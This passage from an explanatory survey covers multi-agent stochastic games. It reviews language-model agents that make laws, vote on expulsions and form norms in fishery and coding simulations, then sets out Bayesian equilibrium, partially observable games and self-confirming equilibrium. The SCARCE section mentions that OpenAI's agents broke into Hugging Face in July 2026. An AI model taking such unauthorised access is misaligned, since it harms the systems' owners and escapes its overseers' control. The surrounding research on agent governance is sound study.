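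Sₜ₊₁ = min( Cₜ₊₁, 2 · max[0, Sₜ − Σ rᵢₜ] )

where rᵢₜ is agent i's catch in round t and C is the most fish the lake can hold. The fish that remain after the harvest double, up to that capacity. A full lake with a capacity of 100 can therefore supply 50 fish a round indefinitely.

Each agent needs 7 fish a round. An agent that catches fewer draws on its savings, and if these don't cover the gap, it starves and never returns. Rehm used three lakes:

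- In the abundant lake, capacity stays at 100.
- In the strained lake, capacity falls to 65, where the yield is 32.5 a round. Five agents need 35, so they have to save some of the early surplus.
- In the scarce lake, capacity falls to 56, where the yield is 28, exactly enough for four agents.

In a stochastic game model of this experiment, the state must include the fish stock, the round, each agent's savings, the common treasury, who is still in the group and which laws are in force. The actions include fishing, proposing and voting. This applies the technique of treating rules as part of the state, except that here the laws can be almost any short program. Rehm told the agents how to survive but gave them no payoff function, so nobody can calculate the equilibria or call a vote a mistake without first assuming what the agents want.

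After each harvest, the agents hold a discussion, and each may propose one law as a Python program. A law can change catch limits, fines, savings, the treasury and group membership, but it can't create resources. Software first runs the proposal on a copy of the game. If the program breaks a constraint, the agent that wrote it gets an error message and up to two chances to repair it. The agents then read a one-sentence summary of each valid proposal and a list of its immediate effects, and vote on it. A law that wins a majority runs every round until the agents repeal or amend it.

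Software applies every limit, fine and expulsion in these laws, so the agents cannot ignore them and never have to spend resources on enforcement. The experiment therefore tests whether a group can choose good rules, but not whether it could uphold them.

Rehm's main measure is intact survival, which means that the group completes all 12 rounds and nobody starves. Expelling a member does not count as a failure. Each percentage comes from 40 runs, five with each of eight language models:

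| Lake | Intact survival without laws | Intact survival with self-made laws |
|---|---|---|
| **Abundant** | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| **Strained** | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| **Scarce** | 0.0% | 2.5% |

On the abundant lake, 30 groups with laws survived intact, compared with 21 without laws. If law-making had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance with probability .035. But Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for that raises the probability to .211. The differences on the other two lakes are not significant.

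The 40 runs also come from only eight models. On the abundant lake, five models did better with law-making, one did worse and two did the same. If each of the six models that changed had been equally likely to do better or worse, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22 percent of the time. One of the five that improved, GPT-5.4 Nano, passed no laws in the main comparison, so laws cannot explain its improvement. The evidence that self-made laws helped is therefore weak, even where fish were plentiful.

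### Laws that agents wrote but did not pass

The groups on the scarce lake could have saved themselves by expelling a member early, and the agents did consider expulsion. Across the three lakes, agents made 2,171 proposals and passed 531. Catch limits made up 47 percent of the proposals, and 35 percent of those passed. Laws that would immediately expel somebody made up 17 percent, but only 1.6 percent of those passed. Getting an expulsion passed was therefore harder than getting one proposed. The instructions list membership among the few things that a law can change, which may be one reason agents proposed expulsion so often.

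Suppose agents care only about how many rounds they survive. Without laws, runs on the scarce lake lasted about 7.5 rounds on average, so the average agent survived at most that long. If the group drew lots at the start, expelled one agent and kept the other four alive for all 12 rounds, the average would be at least 4/5 × 12 = 9.6 rounds. Before the draw, every agent would therefore expect to survive longer with the lottery, but the loser would want to cancel it afterwards.

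In Rehm's procedure, agents vote on an expulsion law after seeing whom it would expel. Of 701 such laws, 689 had programs that gave a rule for choosing an agent instead of naming one, but the software ran the rule before the vote and showed everyone the result. In the runs on the scarce lake without extra reasoning or a treasury, agents voted for expulsion laws they had written far less often when the preview showed that they would be expelled themselves.

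Self-interest does not fully explain the result. When a proposed law on the scarce lake would have expelled at least two agents at once, the agents it would have expelled voted for it 6 percent of the time, but those who would have stayed voted for it only 18 percent of the time. Only one of these 91 proposed laws passed. It expelled four of the five agents, including its author, and three of the four voted for it. That run was the only intact survival among the 40 runs in which groups made laws for the scarce lake, so the measure may have little to do with keeping a group together.

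To find out what voters were responding to, Rehm took one law from a run and varied when it would expel an agent and whether the voters saw a name. Each cell shows how often the eight models voted for it in a follow-up with 1,913 usable ballots:

| | Ballot gives no name | Ballot gives the name |
|---|---|---|
| **Expulsion is immediate** | 15.0% | 9.3% |
| **Expulsion happens only if the stock falls further** | 55.0% | 33.0% |

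Delay made the larger difference. In the main version of this test, two-thirds of the voters asked about a delayed, unnamed expulsion mentioned it in explaining their vote, so they had not simply failed to notice it. Adding a name to the delayed law reduced support from 54 to 15 percent when the name was the voter's own, but only from 56 to 51 percent when it was another agent's.

Rehm concludes that the form of the question influences agents more than their ethical beliefs do. But the two versions of the law also have different consequences, because a conditional expulsion may never happen. In the full simulations, groups passed 66 expulsion laws that had no immediate victim, and a member was later expelled in only 24 of those cases. Of the 31 laws with an immediate victim, 28 were followed by an expulsion. An agent may just be weighing the risk when it rejects an expulsion that is certain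 but accepts one that is only possible.

Wording still had a large effect in another test, where the law and its consequences stayed the same. Under scarcity, agents voted for their own expulsion 34 percent of the time. After a short note about duty to the community, they did so 91 percent of the time, and after a note telling them to put their own survival first, 2.5 percent. The note about duty also endorses expulsion and promises that sacrifice will bring communal survival, so Rehm treats its effect as an upper bound on what framing can do. With such large changes across 5,760 ballots, it is difficult to attribute the votes to any fixed preference in the models.

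Three changes to the procedure raised the rate of intact survival on the scarce lake, again with 40 runs each. When the models reasoned at length before answering, the rate rose from 2.5 to 27.5 percent, and every success involved expulsion. Letting one agent enact laws alone raised the rate to 15 percent, which was not a significant improvement. This dictator passed every expulsion law but enacted slightly fewer laws than voters did.

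The third change, starting the group with 100 units in the treasury, also raised the rate to 27.5 percent. Five agents fall 7 units short each round when the lake is at its lowest capacity, so 100 units would cover 14 such rounds. The agents still had to pass a law to distribute the money, and ten groups kept all five members alive. The treasury and longer reasoning had the same rate of intact survival, but in the runs that reached the last round, an average of 4.3 agents survived with the treasury and 2.2 with longer reasoning. All eleven successes with the treasury came from three of the eight models.

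### Norms that agents enforce themselves

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), the agents enforce the rules as well as choose them. The agents are language models that harvest a shared stock. They aren't given a payoff table, so they have to infer the effects of their actions from what happens. The researchers wanted to avoid familiar games, in which a model might repeat a cooperative strategy from its training data.

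Each round, every agent proposes a norm in plain language, the group votes, and everyone receives the winning text. Agents also see the recent actions and results of a few others, and can pay to punish one of them. Because the norm need not contain a number, agents judge for themselves whether someone has broken it.

To measure the effect of voting, the researchers removed it from some groups. They also removed social learning, in which agents see how well others are doing and can adopt the approaches of the successful ones. A run ended when the stock collapsed, an agent starved or 50 rounds had passed:

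| What agents could do | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| **Neither vote nor learn from others' success** | 16.2 |
| **Only learn from others' success** | 17.6 |
| **Only vote on a norm** | 27.1 |

Groups that could only vote did particularly well if their starting instructions were selfish, lasting 38.2 rounds on average. In some settings they outlasted groups whose members could also imitate each other. Gupta and colleagues suggest that selfish agents imitate whoever is winning in the short term, which makes the group less stable.

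The evidence for voting comes from ten runs per condition with three models, and the averages combine different models and environments. The researchers did not test the language models without punishment, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of enforcement. In a separate simulation, they switched off punishment partway through and the stock then ran down faster, but those agents followed fixed formulas.

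Training may explain much of the models' behavior. The researchers measured how closely the norms of agents in the same group agreed. The level of agreement tended to be similar in groups that used models from the same company, and switching the starting instructions from altruistic to selfish affected it less than switching models. With a fast-growing stock, groups of DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit, while groups of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 lasted about 30 rounds whatever their starting instructions. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the results are sensitive to the prompts.

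### Rules from deliberation and rules from a search

If agents choose poor rules, a designer might do better by finding good ones in advance. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared the two approaches in groups of six agents. Some groups started with no rules and could propose amendments and vote on them every ten turns. Others received a fixed set of rules from an evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly revised candidate rules before play began. A third set had no rules.

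One of their three games resembles the investment game that Koster and colleagues used with people. Each agent receives 10 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a common pool, which the experimenters multiply by m and divide equally. At m = 1.5, an agent gets back only 0.25 of each token it contributes. An agent can also spend 1 token to make another agent lose 3.

The score gives half its weight to productivity, adds credit for survival and subtracts for harm. Its maximum is about 0.60, because an overseer eliminates the weakest agent every ten turns. The groups therefore lived under an outside authority even when they made their own rules. The researchers searched for rules at m = 1.5, then used the same ones at lower values of m:

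| m | No rules | Rules from deliberation | Rules from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.5** | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| **1.0** | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| **0.75** | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The search produced rules that required agents to contribute all 10 tokens and to punish those who did not. These rules work well at m = 1.5. At m = 0.75, each token contributed becomes three-quarters of a token, so the same rules reduce the group's total wealth. Agents who deliberated adjusted their rules, but they had better information than the search because they could see the current value of m. A new search at m = 0.75 might also have found better rules. The reversal is evidence against keeping old rules when conditions change, whether the rules came from agents or from a search.

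The search also did better than deliberation in a grid world where agents gathered resources and built projects. In a trading game, neither method did significantly better than having no rules.

None of the 30 deliberating groups in the main comparison proposed that agents pay to punish one another. Niranjani and colleagues argue that a self-governing group is reluctant to adopt sanctions against its own members. However, only ten of the groups played the game with the pool, and all of them used the same language model, GPT-OSS-120B, so a habit from that model's training could explain the result equally well. Reluctance to penalize also can't be the whole explanation, because the rules that agents wrote include a 5 percent penalty for low contributions. Those rules relied on voluntary compliance, whereas the rule from the search told each agent whom to punish and how much to spend.

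The full study has 180 runs, ten for each condition. Rules from both sources depended on the agents to carry them out.

### Conventions among coding agents

Agents can also develop rules without a procedure for making them. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they used conventions such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to manage shared files. After such an incident, investigators cannot establish when the conventions formed or what sustained them, so the researchers built a controlled setting.

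Five coding agents each try to reconstruct a different program before a deadline, and they share one computer on which only one of them can run code at a time. Before each allocation, each agent states which place in the queue it wants, for how long, and how much it would pay from its private budget. The agents can then exchange private messages before each submits a ranking. Software turns the rankings into a schedule and charges the agents, but it does not enforce promises they make to each other.

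Agents are told to make price the main consideration but are given no rule for ties. In one group, an agent proposed running tasks in order of identification number, because everyone could apply this rule without further discussion. Agents also traded a place now for a place later, and kept their word when doing so required a sacrifice. One explained that a promise isn't a commitment if it holds only when keeping it requires none.

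A dispute in another group resembles an argument over the meaning of a law. The group had agreed to settle equal bids first in favour of the shorter job, and then in favour of the tighter deadline. In round 31, two agents each bid 1,000. One had the shorter job and the other the tighter deadline. The agent with the tighter deadline argued that the group had adopted the order of the two tests when both favoured the same job, so the order shouldn't bind them now that the tests conflicted. The other agent replied that it had lost its place under the same rule in round 19 and had accepted the result.

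Agents made rules in 19 percent of rounds with Claude Opus 5 and 7 percent with Kimi K3, but Kumar and colleagues recorded none with GPT-5.6 Luna or GPT-OSS-120B. Other language models classified the conversations, so these percentages depend partly on those classifications. When agents could revise their bids, the share of negotiations in which they made or cited rules rose from 33 to 73 percent over three tasks, but it fell from 48 to 37 percent when bids were fixed. The researchers suggest that agents turned to settled rules because renegotiating was costly and brought them little.

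Kumar and colleagues analysed more than 1,500 trajectories, but these could come from as few as about 75 independent groups. If each agent's work on each task counts as one trajectory, a group of five agents working through four tasks would produce 20.

The prompts may explain part of the persistence. In tests with GLM-5.3, agents with a memory of earlier rounds exchanged favours in 18 percent of rounds and formed alliances in 27 percent, while agents without one never did either. But the instructions for agents without a memory forbid them to act as though anyone had said anything before. For agents with a memory, a separate prompt asks a model to summarise older rounds and to keep conditional promises almost word for word, along with any rule for breaking ties. The designers did not tell the agents what to promise or which rules to adopt, but they did ensure that agents with a memory would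 still see earlier promises and rules.

Kumar and colleagues have not established whether these conventions helped the groups. None of the agents completed its program in the first task, and some alliances excluded other agents from the computer. Cooperation also tended to weaken later in a run, when agents began to outbid one another. The researchers leave open whether agents would develop sanctions against a partner that broke an agreement.

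## Incomplete information and Bayesian equilibrium

The agents in these experiments dealt with others whose aims and methods they did not fully know. The fishery equilibria assume that each crew knows the other's payoffs and patience, the condition of the stock and the odds that it will change. Real crews may lack some or all of this knowledge.

### Four kinds of ignorance

| What a crew does not know | Example in the fishery | How a modeller can represent it |
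|---|---|---|
| **The current state** | A crew has only a sonar reading, which may be wrong | Each crew receives an observation instead of the state |
| **Others' payoffs** | The other crew may care only about this season | The other crew has a type that it alone knows |
| **The transition odds** | Nobody knows how likely a depleted stock is to recover | The odds are a hidden part of the state that never changes |
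| **How others decide** | The other crew may act out of habit, against its own interests | The other crew's decision rule is its type |

Game theorists distinguish imperfect from incomplete information. Agents with imperfect information know the game but have not seen everything that has happened in it, as when a crew cannot see the stock. Agents with incomplete information do not know the game itself, as when a crew does not know the other crew's payoffs or the transition odds.

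Ignorance of how others decide does not fit either description well, because the game's definition does not specify how players decide. Equilibrium analysis usually excludes this ignorance by assuming that agents correctly expect one another's policies.

### Types and the common prior

John Harsanyi showed in 1967 and 1968 how to turn incomplete information into imperfect information. *On the Equilibrium Elicitation of Markov Games Through Information Design* (Zhang and Zhu, 2021) describes how he adds a fictional first move by "Nature", which randomly draws a type for each agent. An agent's type summarises its private information, and each agent sees only its own type. All the agents know the probabilities that Nature uses, called the common prior, and they know that the others know them.

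Suppose, for example, that the second crew's discount factor is either 1/2 (patient) or 0 (impatient). An impatient crew cares only about the current season, so it always overfishes. Before the first season, Nature makes the second crew impatient with probability p and patient with probability 1 − p, and only that crew sees the result. The first crew now knows the whole game, including p, but not the result of the draw.

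The same device works for unknown transition probabilities or rewards, even with a single agent. Nature draws them once without revealing them, and the agent revises its beliefs as it gains experience. Garrido-Merchán calculates the value of this experience for an agent with three pulls on two slot machines. One machine is known to pay 1 half the time. The other pays 1 with an unknown probability, and every value from 0 to 1 is initially equally likely. For a single pull, the machines are equally good. Over three pulls, the best plan starts with the unknown machine and earns 1.67 on average, compared with 1.5 from using only the known machine, because the agent can stay with the unknown machine after a win and switch after a loss.

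Other agents can also learn from an agent's experiments. An agent may even give up some payoff to hide its type from them, which a lone agent never has a reason to do.

### Partially observable stochastic games

A partially observable stochastic game adds three components to a stochastic game:

- a set of possible observations for each agent
- an observation function Z(o | s′, a), the probability that the agents receive the observations o after joint action a leads to state s′
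- a probability distribution over the initial state

Each agent sees only its own observations and actions, so its policy assigns probabilities to actions after each history of them. If every agent's observation reveals the state, the game is an ordinary stochastic game. The modeller represents types as components of the state that never change, and each agent's first observation reveals its own type.

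Garrido-Merchán illustrates the model with two rescuers who want the same thing. A victim is behind the left or the right door with equal probability. Each rescuer receives a private signal that is correct with probability 0.8, and then enters a door. Together they score 10 if both enter the victim's door, −10 if both enter the empty one, and a separate penalty if they enter different doors.

If both rescuers follow their signals, they are both right with probability 0.64, both wrong with probability 0.04, and split up with probability 0.32. When the penalty for splitting up is 2, they average 5.36 by following the signals. When the penalty is 20, they average −0.4, and would do better to ignore the signals and always enter the same door, which averages 0. A planner who saw both signals and chose one door for both rescuers would average 6 in either case. The signals are equally accurate in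 the two cases, so whether the rescuers should use them depends on the penalty for splitting up.

### Bayesian and perfect Bayesian equilibrium

In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, every type of every agent does as well as it can, given what it believes about the others' types:

E[ Vᵢ(π) | θᵢ ] ≥ E[ Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) | θᵢ ] for every agent i, every type θᵢ with positive probability and every policy πᵢ′

The expectation is over the other agents' types, using the probabilities agent i gets by updating the common prior on its own type. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game that includes Nature's move.

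In a one-shot example from Garrido-Merchán, a firm decides whether to enter a market. The incumbent must decide whether to fight or accommodate without knowing whether the entrant is strong or weak. The entrant's payoff comes first:

| | Incumbent fights | Incumbent accommodates |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong firm enters** | 1, −1 | 3, 1 |
| **Weak firm enters** | −2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Firm stays out** | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |

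Suppose the firm is strong with probability 0.6. If both types enter, the incumbent expects 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = 0.2 from fighting and 1 from accommodating. It therefore accommodates, and both types gain by entering. When the probability is below 1/3, the incumbent would fight if both types entered, so entry by both is no longer an equilibrium. A weak firm thus benefits from a high enough probability of being strong, although its payoff from each outcome doesn't depend on that probability.

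In a game with several stages, Bayesian Nash equilibrium allows threats that nobody would carry out. A crew could threaten to cut an overfisher's net even if it would rather leave the net alone when the time came, as long as no type is expected to overfish and test the threat. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium excludes such threats. It specifies each agent's beliefs as well as its policy, and it has two requirements:

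1. After every history an agent might observe, its policy is the best one from then on, given its beliefs and the others' policies.
2. The agent's beliefs follow from the policies by Bayes' rule, whenever the policies give its observations a positive probability.

*Stochastic Game with Interactive Information Acquisition* (Zhang and Zhu, 2023) combines this idea with Markov perfect equilibrium. At each stage, every agent chooses a costly source of information about the unseen state, then acts on what it learns. In the fishery, a crew might choose between a cheap sonar and an accurate one, knowing that the other crew faces the same choice.

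### The fishery with an unknown partner

Suppose the stock is plentiful and the first crew's discount factor is 1/2. With probability p, the second crew is impatient. If it is patient, its discount factor is also 1/2, and it follows the permanent trigger strategy, restraining itself until it sees overfishing. Both crews can see the stock and each other's actions.

Against a patient partner, restraint is worth 6 and overfishing 5.25, as before. If the first crew starts with restraint and the second is impatient, the first earns 1 in the first season and learns that its partner is impatient. The stock is then equally likely to be plentiful or depleted, and permanent overfishing is worth 3 if it is plentiful and 2 if it is depleted. The total is 1 + 1/2 × 2.5 = 2.25. If the first crew starts by overfishing against an impatient partner, both overfish forever, which is worth 3.

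| First crew's opening move | Second crew is patient | Second crew is impatient |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 6 | 2.25 |
| **Overfish** | 5.25 | 3 |

Opening with restraint is therefore worth 6(1 − p) + 2.25p, and opening with overfishing is worth 5.25(1 − p) + 3p. Restraint earns 0.75 more than overfishing if the partner is patient and 0.75 less if it is not, so it is the better opening when p is below 1/2.

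The calculation also covers the case in which neither crew knows the other's patience. Suppose each is impatient with probability p, independently of the other. If p is at most 1/2, there is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which patient crews restrain themselves until they see overfishing. Each crew learns the other's type in the first season. At p = 0.3, the probability that both crews are patient is 0.49, and in that case the stock is permanently safe.

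When p is above 1/2, this arrangement fails even if both crews are patient. If both then overfish from the start, neither learns that the other would have been willing to cooperate. Permanent overfishing is also an equilibrium at every lower value of p, as it was when the crews had complete information.

More patience makes opening with restraint much less risky. If patient crews have a discount factor of 0.9, restraint gains 16.55 against a patient partner and loses only 0.55 against an impatient one, so it is the better opening unless the partner is more than about 97 percent likely to be impatient.

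The example also shows a gap in the definition of perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Suppose a crew restrains itself in the first season and overfishes in the second. Neither type does this in equilibrium, so Bayes' rule does not determine what the other crew should believe. The other crew could conclude that a patient partner made a mistake and respond with one season of punishment. Or it could conclude that the partner was impatient after all and overfish for ever. The definition allows either belief, though stricter versions exclude some beliefs of this kind.

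### Beliefs about beliefs

A single agent that cannot see the state can replace its whole history with a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, because nothing else in the history would help it predict what comes next. The agent then faces an ordinary Markov decision process in which its belief is the state.

Garrido-Merchán explains why this fails with two agents. The first agent has to predict what the second will do, which depends on a history the first has not seen. The first agent therefore needs a belief about what the second believes. But the second agent's behaviour also depends on what it thinks the first believes, so the first needs a belief about that too, and so on without end.

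These higher-level beliefs can decide the outcome. Suppose that both crews in the fishery are patient, with a discount factor of 1/2, and that each thinks the other is impatient with probability 0.3, which is low enough for restraint. But suppose each crew also thinks, wrongly, that the other puts this probability at 0.6. Each then expects even a patient partner to overfish for ever, so both overfish and ruin the stock, even though both would be willing to cooperate and each thinks the other is probably patient.

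Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed in 1985 that a single type can encode a player's infinite sequence of beliefs about beliefs. Harsanyi's method therefore loses nothing in principle, but the types may be too complex to write down. In 2005, Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi built a planning model in which agents hold explicit models of one another. In practice, the nesting of these models has to stop at some finite depth.

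Even without explicit beliefs about beliefs, the number of policies grows very quickly with the length of the game. With two actions and two possible observations per stage, an agent can have 64 histories after three stages and over a million after ten. It has about two million deterministic policies in a three-stage game and more than 10¹⁰² in a five-stage game.

### The common-information method

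Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues (2012), in *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*, identified games in which agents with different information can still plan one stage at a time. Their method separates the common information, which all the agents know, from each agent's private information.

Suppose each crew takes a sonar reading at the start of every season, and the reading is correct with probability 0.8. At the end of the season, both crews publish their readings and what they did. The published record is common information, and each crew's latest reading is private.

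The first step is to calculate the public belief, which is the probability of each combination of state and private information, given the common information. If the stock is 50 percent likely to be plentiful, given the record, the public belief assigns 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32 to a plentiful stock with two correct readings. It assigns 0.08 to each of the two combinations with a plentiful stock and one wrong reading, and 0.02 to a plentiful stock with two wrong readings. The corresponding combinations with a depleted stock have the same probabilities. Anyone who reads the record can calculate these numbers.

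The second step replaces each crew with an imaginary coordinator who sees only the common information. The coordinator chooses a prescription, a rule such as "restrain if the reading is good and overfish if it is bad", and the crew applies the rule to its own reading. The coordinator chooses a rule rather than an action because the best action depends on the crew's reading, which the coordinator has not seen. Since both coordinators have the same information, neither has to guess what the other knows.

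After each season, newly published information z and the prescriptions γ₁ and γ₂ turn the public belief b into a new one:

b′ = F(b, γ₁, γ₂, z)

The public belief can now serve as the state of a stochastic game between the coordinators. If the game has a fixed last season, the third step is to work backwards from it, finding prescriptions that are best responses to each other for each public belief in each season. Each time, this means solving a one-shot Bayesian game in which each crew's type is its reading.

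Nayyar and colleagues need two conditions:

1. Common information never shrinks, and fixed rules determine how common and private information change from stage to stage.
2. The public belief does not depend on the policies that the agents have been following, so that b′ = F(b, z).

The publishing crews meet the second condition, because once everyone knows what a crew saw and did last season, the rule connecting the two makes no difference. With a longer publishing delay, the condition would generally fail, because people would have to use a crew's policy to infer its unpublished readings from its actions. It still holds with longer delays in some special cases, such as when only one agent affects the state and the other promptly sees all of that agent's observations and actions.

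The fishery with patient and impatient crews violates the second condition. A season of overfishing proves that a crew is impatient only if patient crews would have restrained themselves. Beliefs therefore depend on policies, and the best policies depend on beliefs, so one cannot solve the game backward from the last season. The example was easy to solve only because the crews learned everything relevant in a single season.

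Some results still hold in zero-sum games without the second condition. Kartik and Nayyar (2019), in *Upper and Lower Values in Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*, show that working backwards over public beliefs still gives the value of the game if it has one. Otherwise, the calculation gives bounds on what each player can secure. For games that are not zero-sum, they point out that existing methods for finding perfect Bayesian equilibria of this kind assume that such equilibria exist, which may not be true.

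The method has drawbacks even where it applies. It excludes punishments for past conduct that the public belief no longer reflects, much as a restriction to stationary policies rules out some punishments. The number of prescriptions also grows quickly. Each rescuer had four prescriptions because there were two signals and two doors. According to Garrido-Merchán, three agents with eight possible private observations and four actions each have about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ combinations of prescriptions at a single stage.

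### When nobody knows the state

Ignorance of the state can cause trouble even when all the agents have the same information. In a hidden stochastic game, the agents see one another's actions and receive the same public signals about the state. The fishery becomes such a game if both crews rely on one published survey of the stock. Renault and Ziliotto mention a similar case in which firms compete to sell a natural resource without knowing how much of it remains.

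The agents share a single belief about the state, so they do not need beliefs about each other's beliefs. But their shared belief can take infinitely many values, so results about games with finitely many observed states no longer apply. In those games, one can always choose an equilibrium payoff for each discount factor δ so that the payoffs converge as δ approaches 1. This is impossible in Renault and Ziliotto's hidden game, because its equilibrium payoffs keep moving between two separate ranges as the agents become more patient.

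The game is symmetric, with 13 states and two agents who each have four actions. The result still holds if the payoffs change slightly, or if a mediator can exchange private messages with the agents at every stage.

Not knowing the state can also help agents cooperate. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Maria Kleshnina and colleagues, 2023) models players who move between two prisoner's dilemmas. In some of these games, cooperation evolved only if the players knew which dilemma they were in, but in others it was most common when they did not know.

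A variation on the fishery shows one way that ignorance can help sustain restraint. Suppose that the stock never runs down, δ is 0.6, and mutual restraint pays each crew 3 a season while mutual overfishing pays 2. The price of fish varies at random. In half the seasons a crew that overfishes alone gains an extra 1.8, and in the other half it gains an extra 0.2. The worst punishment for overfishing is the permanent loss of 1 a season starting next season, which is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 1.5 today. Crews that know the price before fishing will overfish when the gain is 1.8, because it exceeds 1.5. Crews that learn the price only afterwards base their choice on the average gain, 1, which is less than 1.5, so they can restrain themselves every season.

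### Planning and learning with limited information

For a single agent that cannot see the state, finding the best policy over a limited number of stages is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. These problems probably take exponential time in the worst case. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that the problem is harder still for two or more agents with identical rewards. Garrido-Merchán explains that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case of this harder problem, a conclusion that does not depend on an unproven conjecture. If the number of stages is unlimited, no algorithm can solve every case.

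Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, asked which assumptions make such games manageable. One is that agents share enough of their information. The other is observability, which requires the agents' combined observations to distinguish between different beliefs about the state. If O turns a belief into the probabilities of what the agents will observe, there must be a number γ > 0 such that

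‖O(b) − O(b′)‖ ≥ γ · ‖b − b′‖ for all beliefs b and b′

where the double bars denote the sum of absolute differences. A sonar that is right 80 percent of the time satisfies this with γ = 0.6. A broken sonar that gives the same reading whatever the stock does not satisfy it for any positive γ.

Liu and Zhang proved that with only one of the two assumptions, finding even an approximate Nash, correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium is PSPACE-hard, including in zero-sum games and in games where all agents have the same rewards.

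With both assumptions, planning can rely on a short memory. If observations are informative, old ones add little to what recent ones reveal about the state. For two crews with two actions and two possible readings each, the complete common and private histories have at least 16⁹ combinations by the tenth season, or nearly 69 billion. Keeping only the last three seasons reduces this to 16³, or 4,096. Liu and Zhang's planning algorithm also requires public beliefs that do not depend on policies. With these conditions met, it finds an approximate equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. In games like the fishery, where interests partly conflict, this is a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium. Liu and Zhang also give a learning algorithm with similar guarantees for agents that do not know the transition probabilities.

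The rules in these theorems require agents to publish their readings truthfully, so the results do not show that self-interested crews would choose to share them.

*Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that agents can reach an approximate Nash equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time without communicating, even when each sees only its own actions and observations. The result requires each agent's part of the state to change independently of the others, so that agents affect one another only through rewards. The game must also have a potential, a single function that changes in step with an agent's own value whenever only that agent changes its policy. The fishery does not meet the first requirement, because both crews draw on the same stock.

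Another approach gives agents more information during training than they will have afterwards. A simulator can reveal the true state, for example, or show each agent what the others observe. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses two common ways of using this privileged information. In one, expert distillation, an expert learns with full access to the state, and a student with limited observations learns to imitate it. Cai and colleagues showed that this can produce a poor student even when observations are informative. For instance, an expert that always sees the fish has no reason to pay for a survey, so a student that imitates it never learns to order one. They also proved that distillation is efficient if, roughly, an agent can track the state exactly from its observations.

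The other method uses the privileged information to train a separate estimate of how good the agent's situation is, then uses that estimate to adjust a policy that relies only on ordinary observations. Cai and colleagues modified this method to also learn beliefs about the hidden state. Their version needs a polynomial amount of experience and quasi-polynomial computing time when observations are informative. They also extended both methods to several agents. The approach suits a designer who trains all the agents in a simulator, but crews that meet for the first time in a real fishery have nobody to show them the true stock or each other's readings.

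### The dispute over the common prior

Bayesian equilibrium assumes that all agents start from the same probabilities and know that they do. Harsanyi defended this assumption by arguing that differences in belief should come from differences in information. Two rational crews that knew exactly the same things would have no grounds for different estimates, so if they disagree, one must have seen something the other has not. The modeller can include that evidence in their types.

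Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if agents with a common prior have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities for an event, those probabilities must be equal. Garrido-Merchán gives an example with four equally likely cases. Ann can tell only whether the case is one of the first two or one of the last two. Bob can identify cases 1 and 4 but cannot tell 2 from 3. In case 2, Ann is certain that the case is one of the first two, while Bob thinks this is 50 percent likely. They can disagree because neither knows the other's estimate. If Ann announced that she was certain, Bob could rule out case 3 and would agree with her.

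Critics reply that people often still disagree after hearing each other's views, and that this does not make them irrational. Bayes' rule determines how an agent revises its initial probabilities but not which ones it starts with. One crew might start with a probability of 0.2 that a stranger is impatient and another with 0.7, without either making an error in reasoning. Nature's draw is also fictional, so there may be no true value of p for the crews to discover.

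Harsanyi's defence is most convincing when the prior describes a real population. If 30 of the 100 crews in a region are known to be impatient, two crews that meet at random have good reason to agree on p = 0.3. Garrido-Merchán interprets a learning agent's prior as the distribution of situations and partners it meets in training, so agents trained on the same population share a prior. Agents from separate developers may not, which is one reason theorists have also proposed equilibria that do not assume a common prior.

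Even a large population may not provide the evidence that the crews need, because public records show only how crews behave. In a region where everyone overfishes, patient crews behave exactly like impatient ones, so catch records cannot show whether p is above or below 1/2.

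## Equilibrium without a shared prior

Agents that start with different beliefs can each hold a false belief forever if nothing they see contradicts it. Some kinds of equilibrium allow this and require only that each agent's beliefs fit its own experience. Others don't use beliefs, and instead require policies that work whatever the unknown facts are.

### Beliefs that experience never contradicts

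Drew Fudenberg and David Levine defined self-confirming equilibrium in 1993. Each agent has a belief about the others' policies, and two conditions hold:

1. The agent's policy is a best response to its belief.
2. The belief is correct about everything the agent observes while all the agents follow their policies.

A Nash equilibrium demands more, because there the agents must also be right about how the others would respond if they acted differently.

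Suppose δ is 0.9 and both crews in the two-boat fishery have overfished for years, so the stock is depleted. Each crew expects the other to overfish whatever happens. In fact, either crew would restrain itself from then on if it saw the other stay in port for one season. Overfishing forever is worth 10 to a crew. Each crew thinks a season in port followed by more overfishing would be worth 9, since it would give up 1 without changing the other's behaviour. In fact, a crew that stayed in port and then kept restraining itself would get 0.9 × 27 = 24.3. Because neither crew stays in port, neither learns that its belief is wrong. This is a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because either crew could gain 14.3 by changing its policy.

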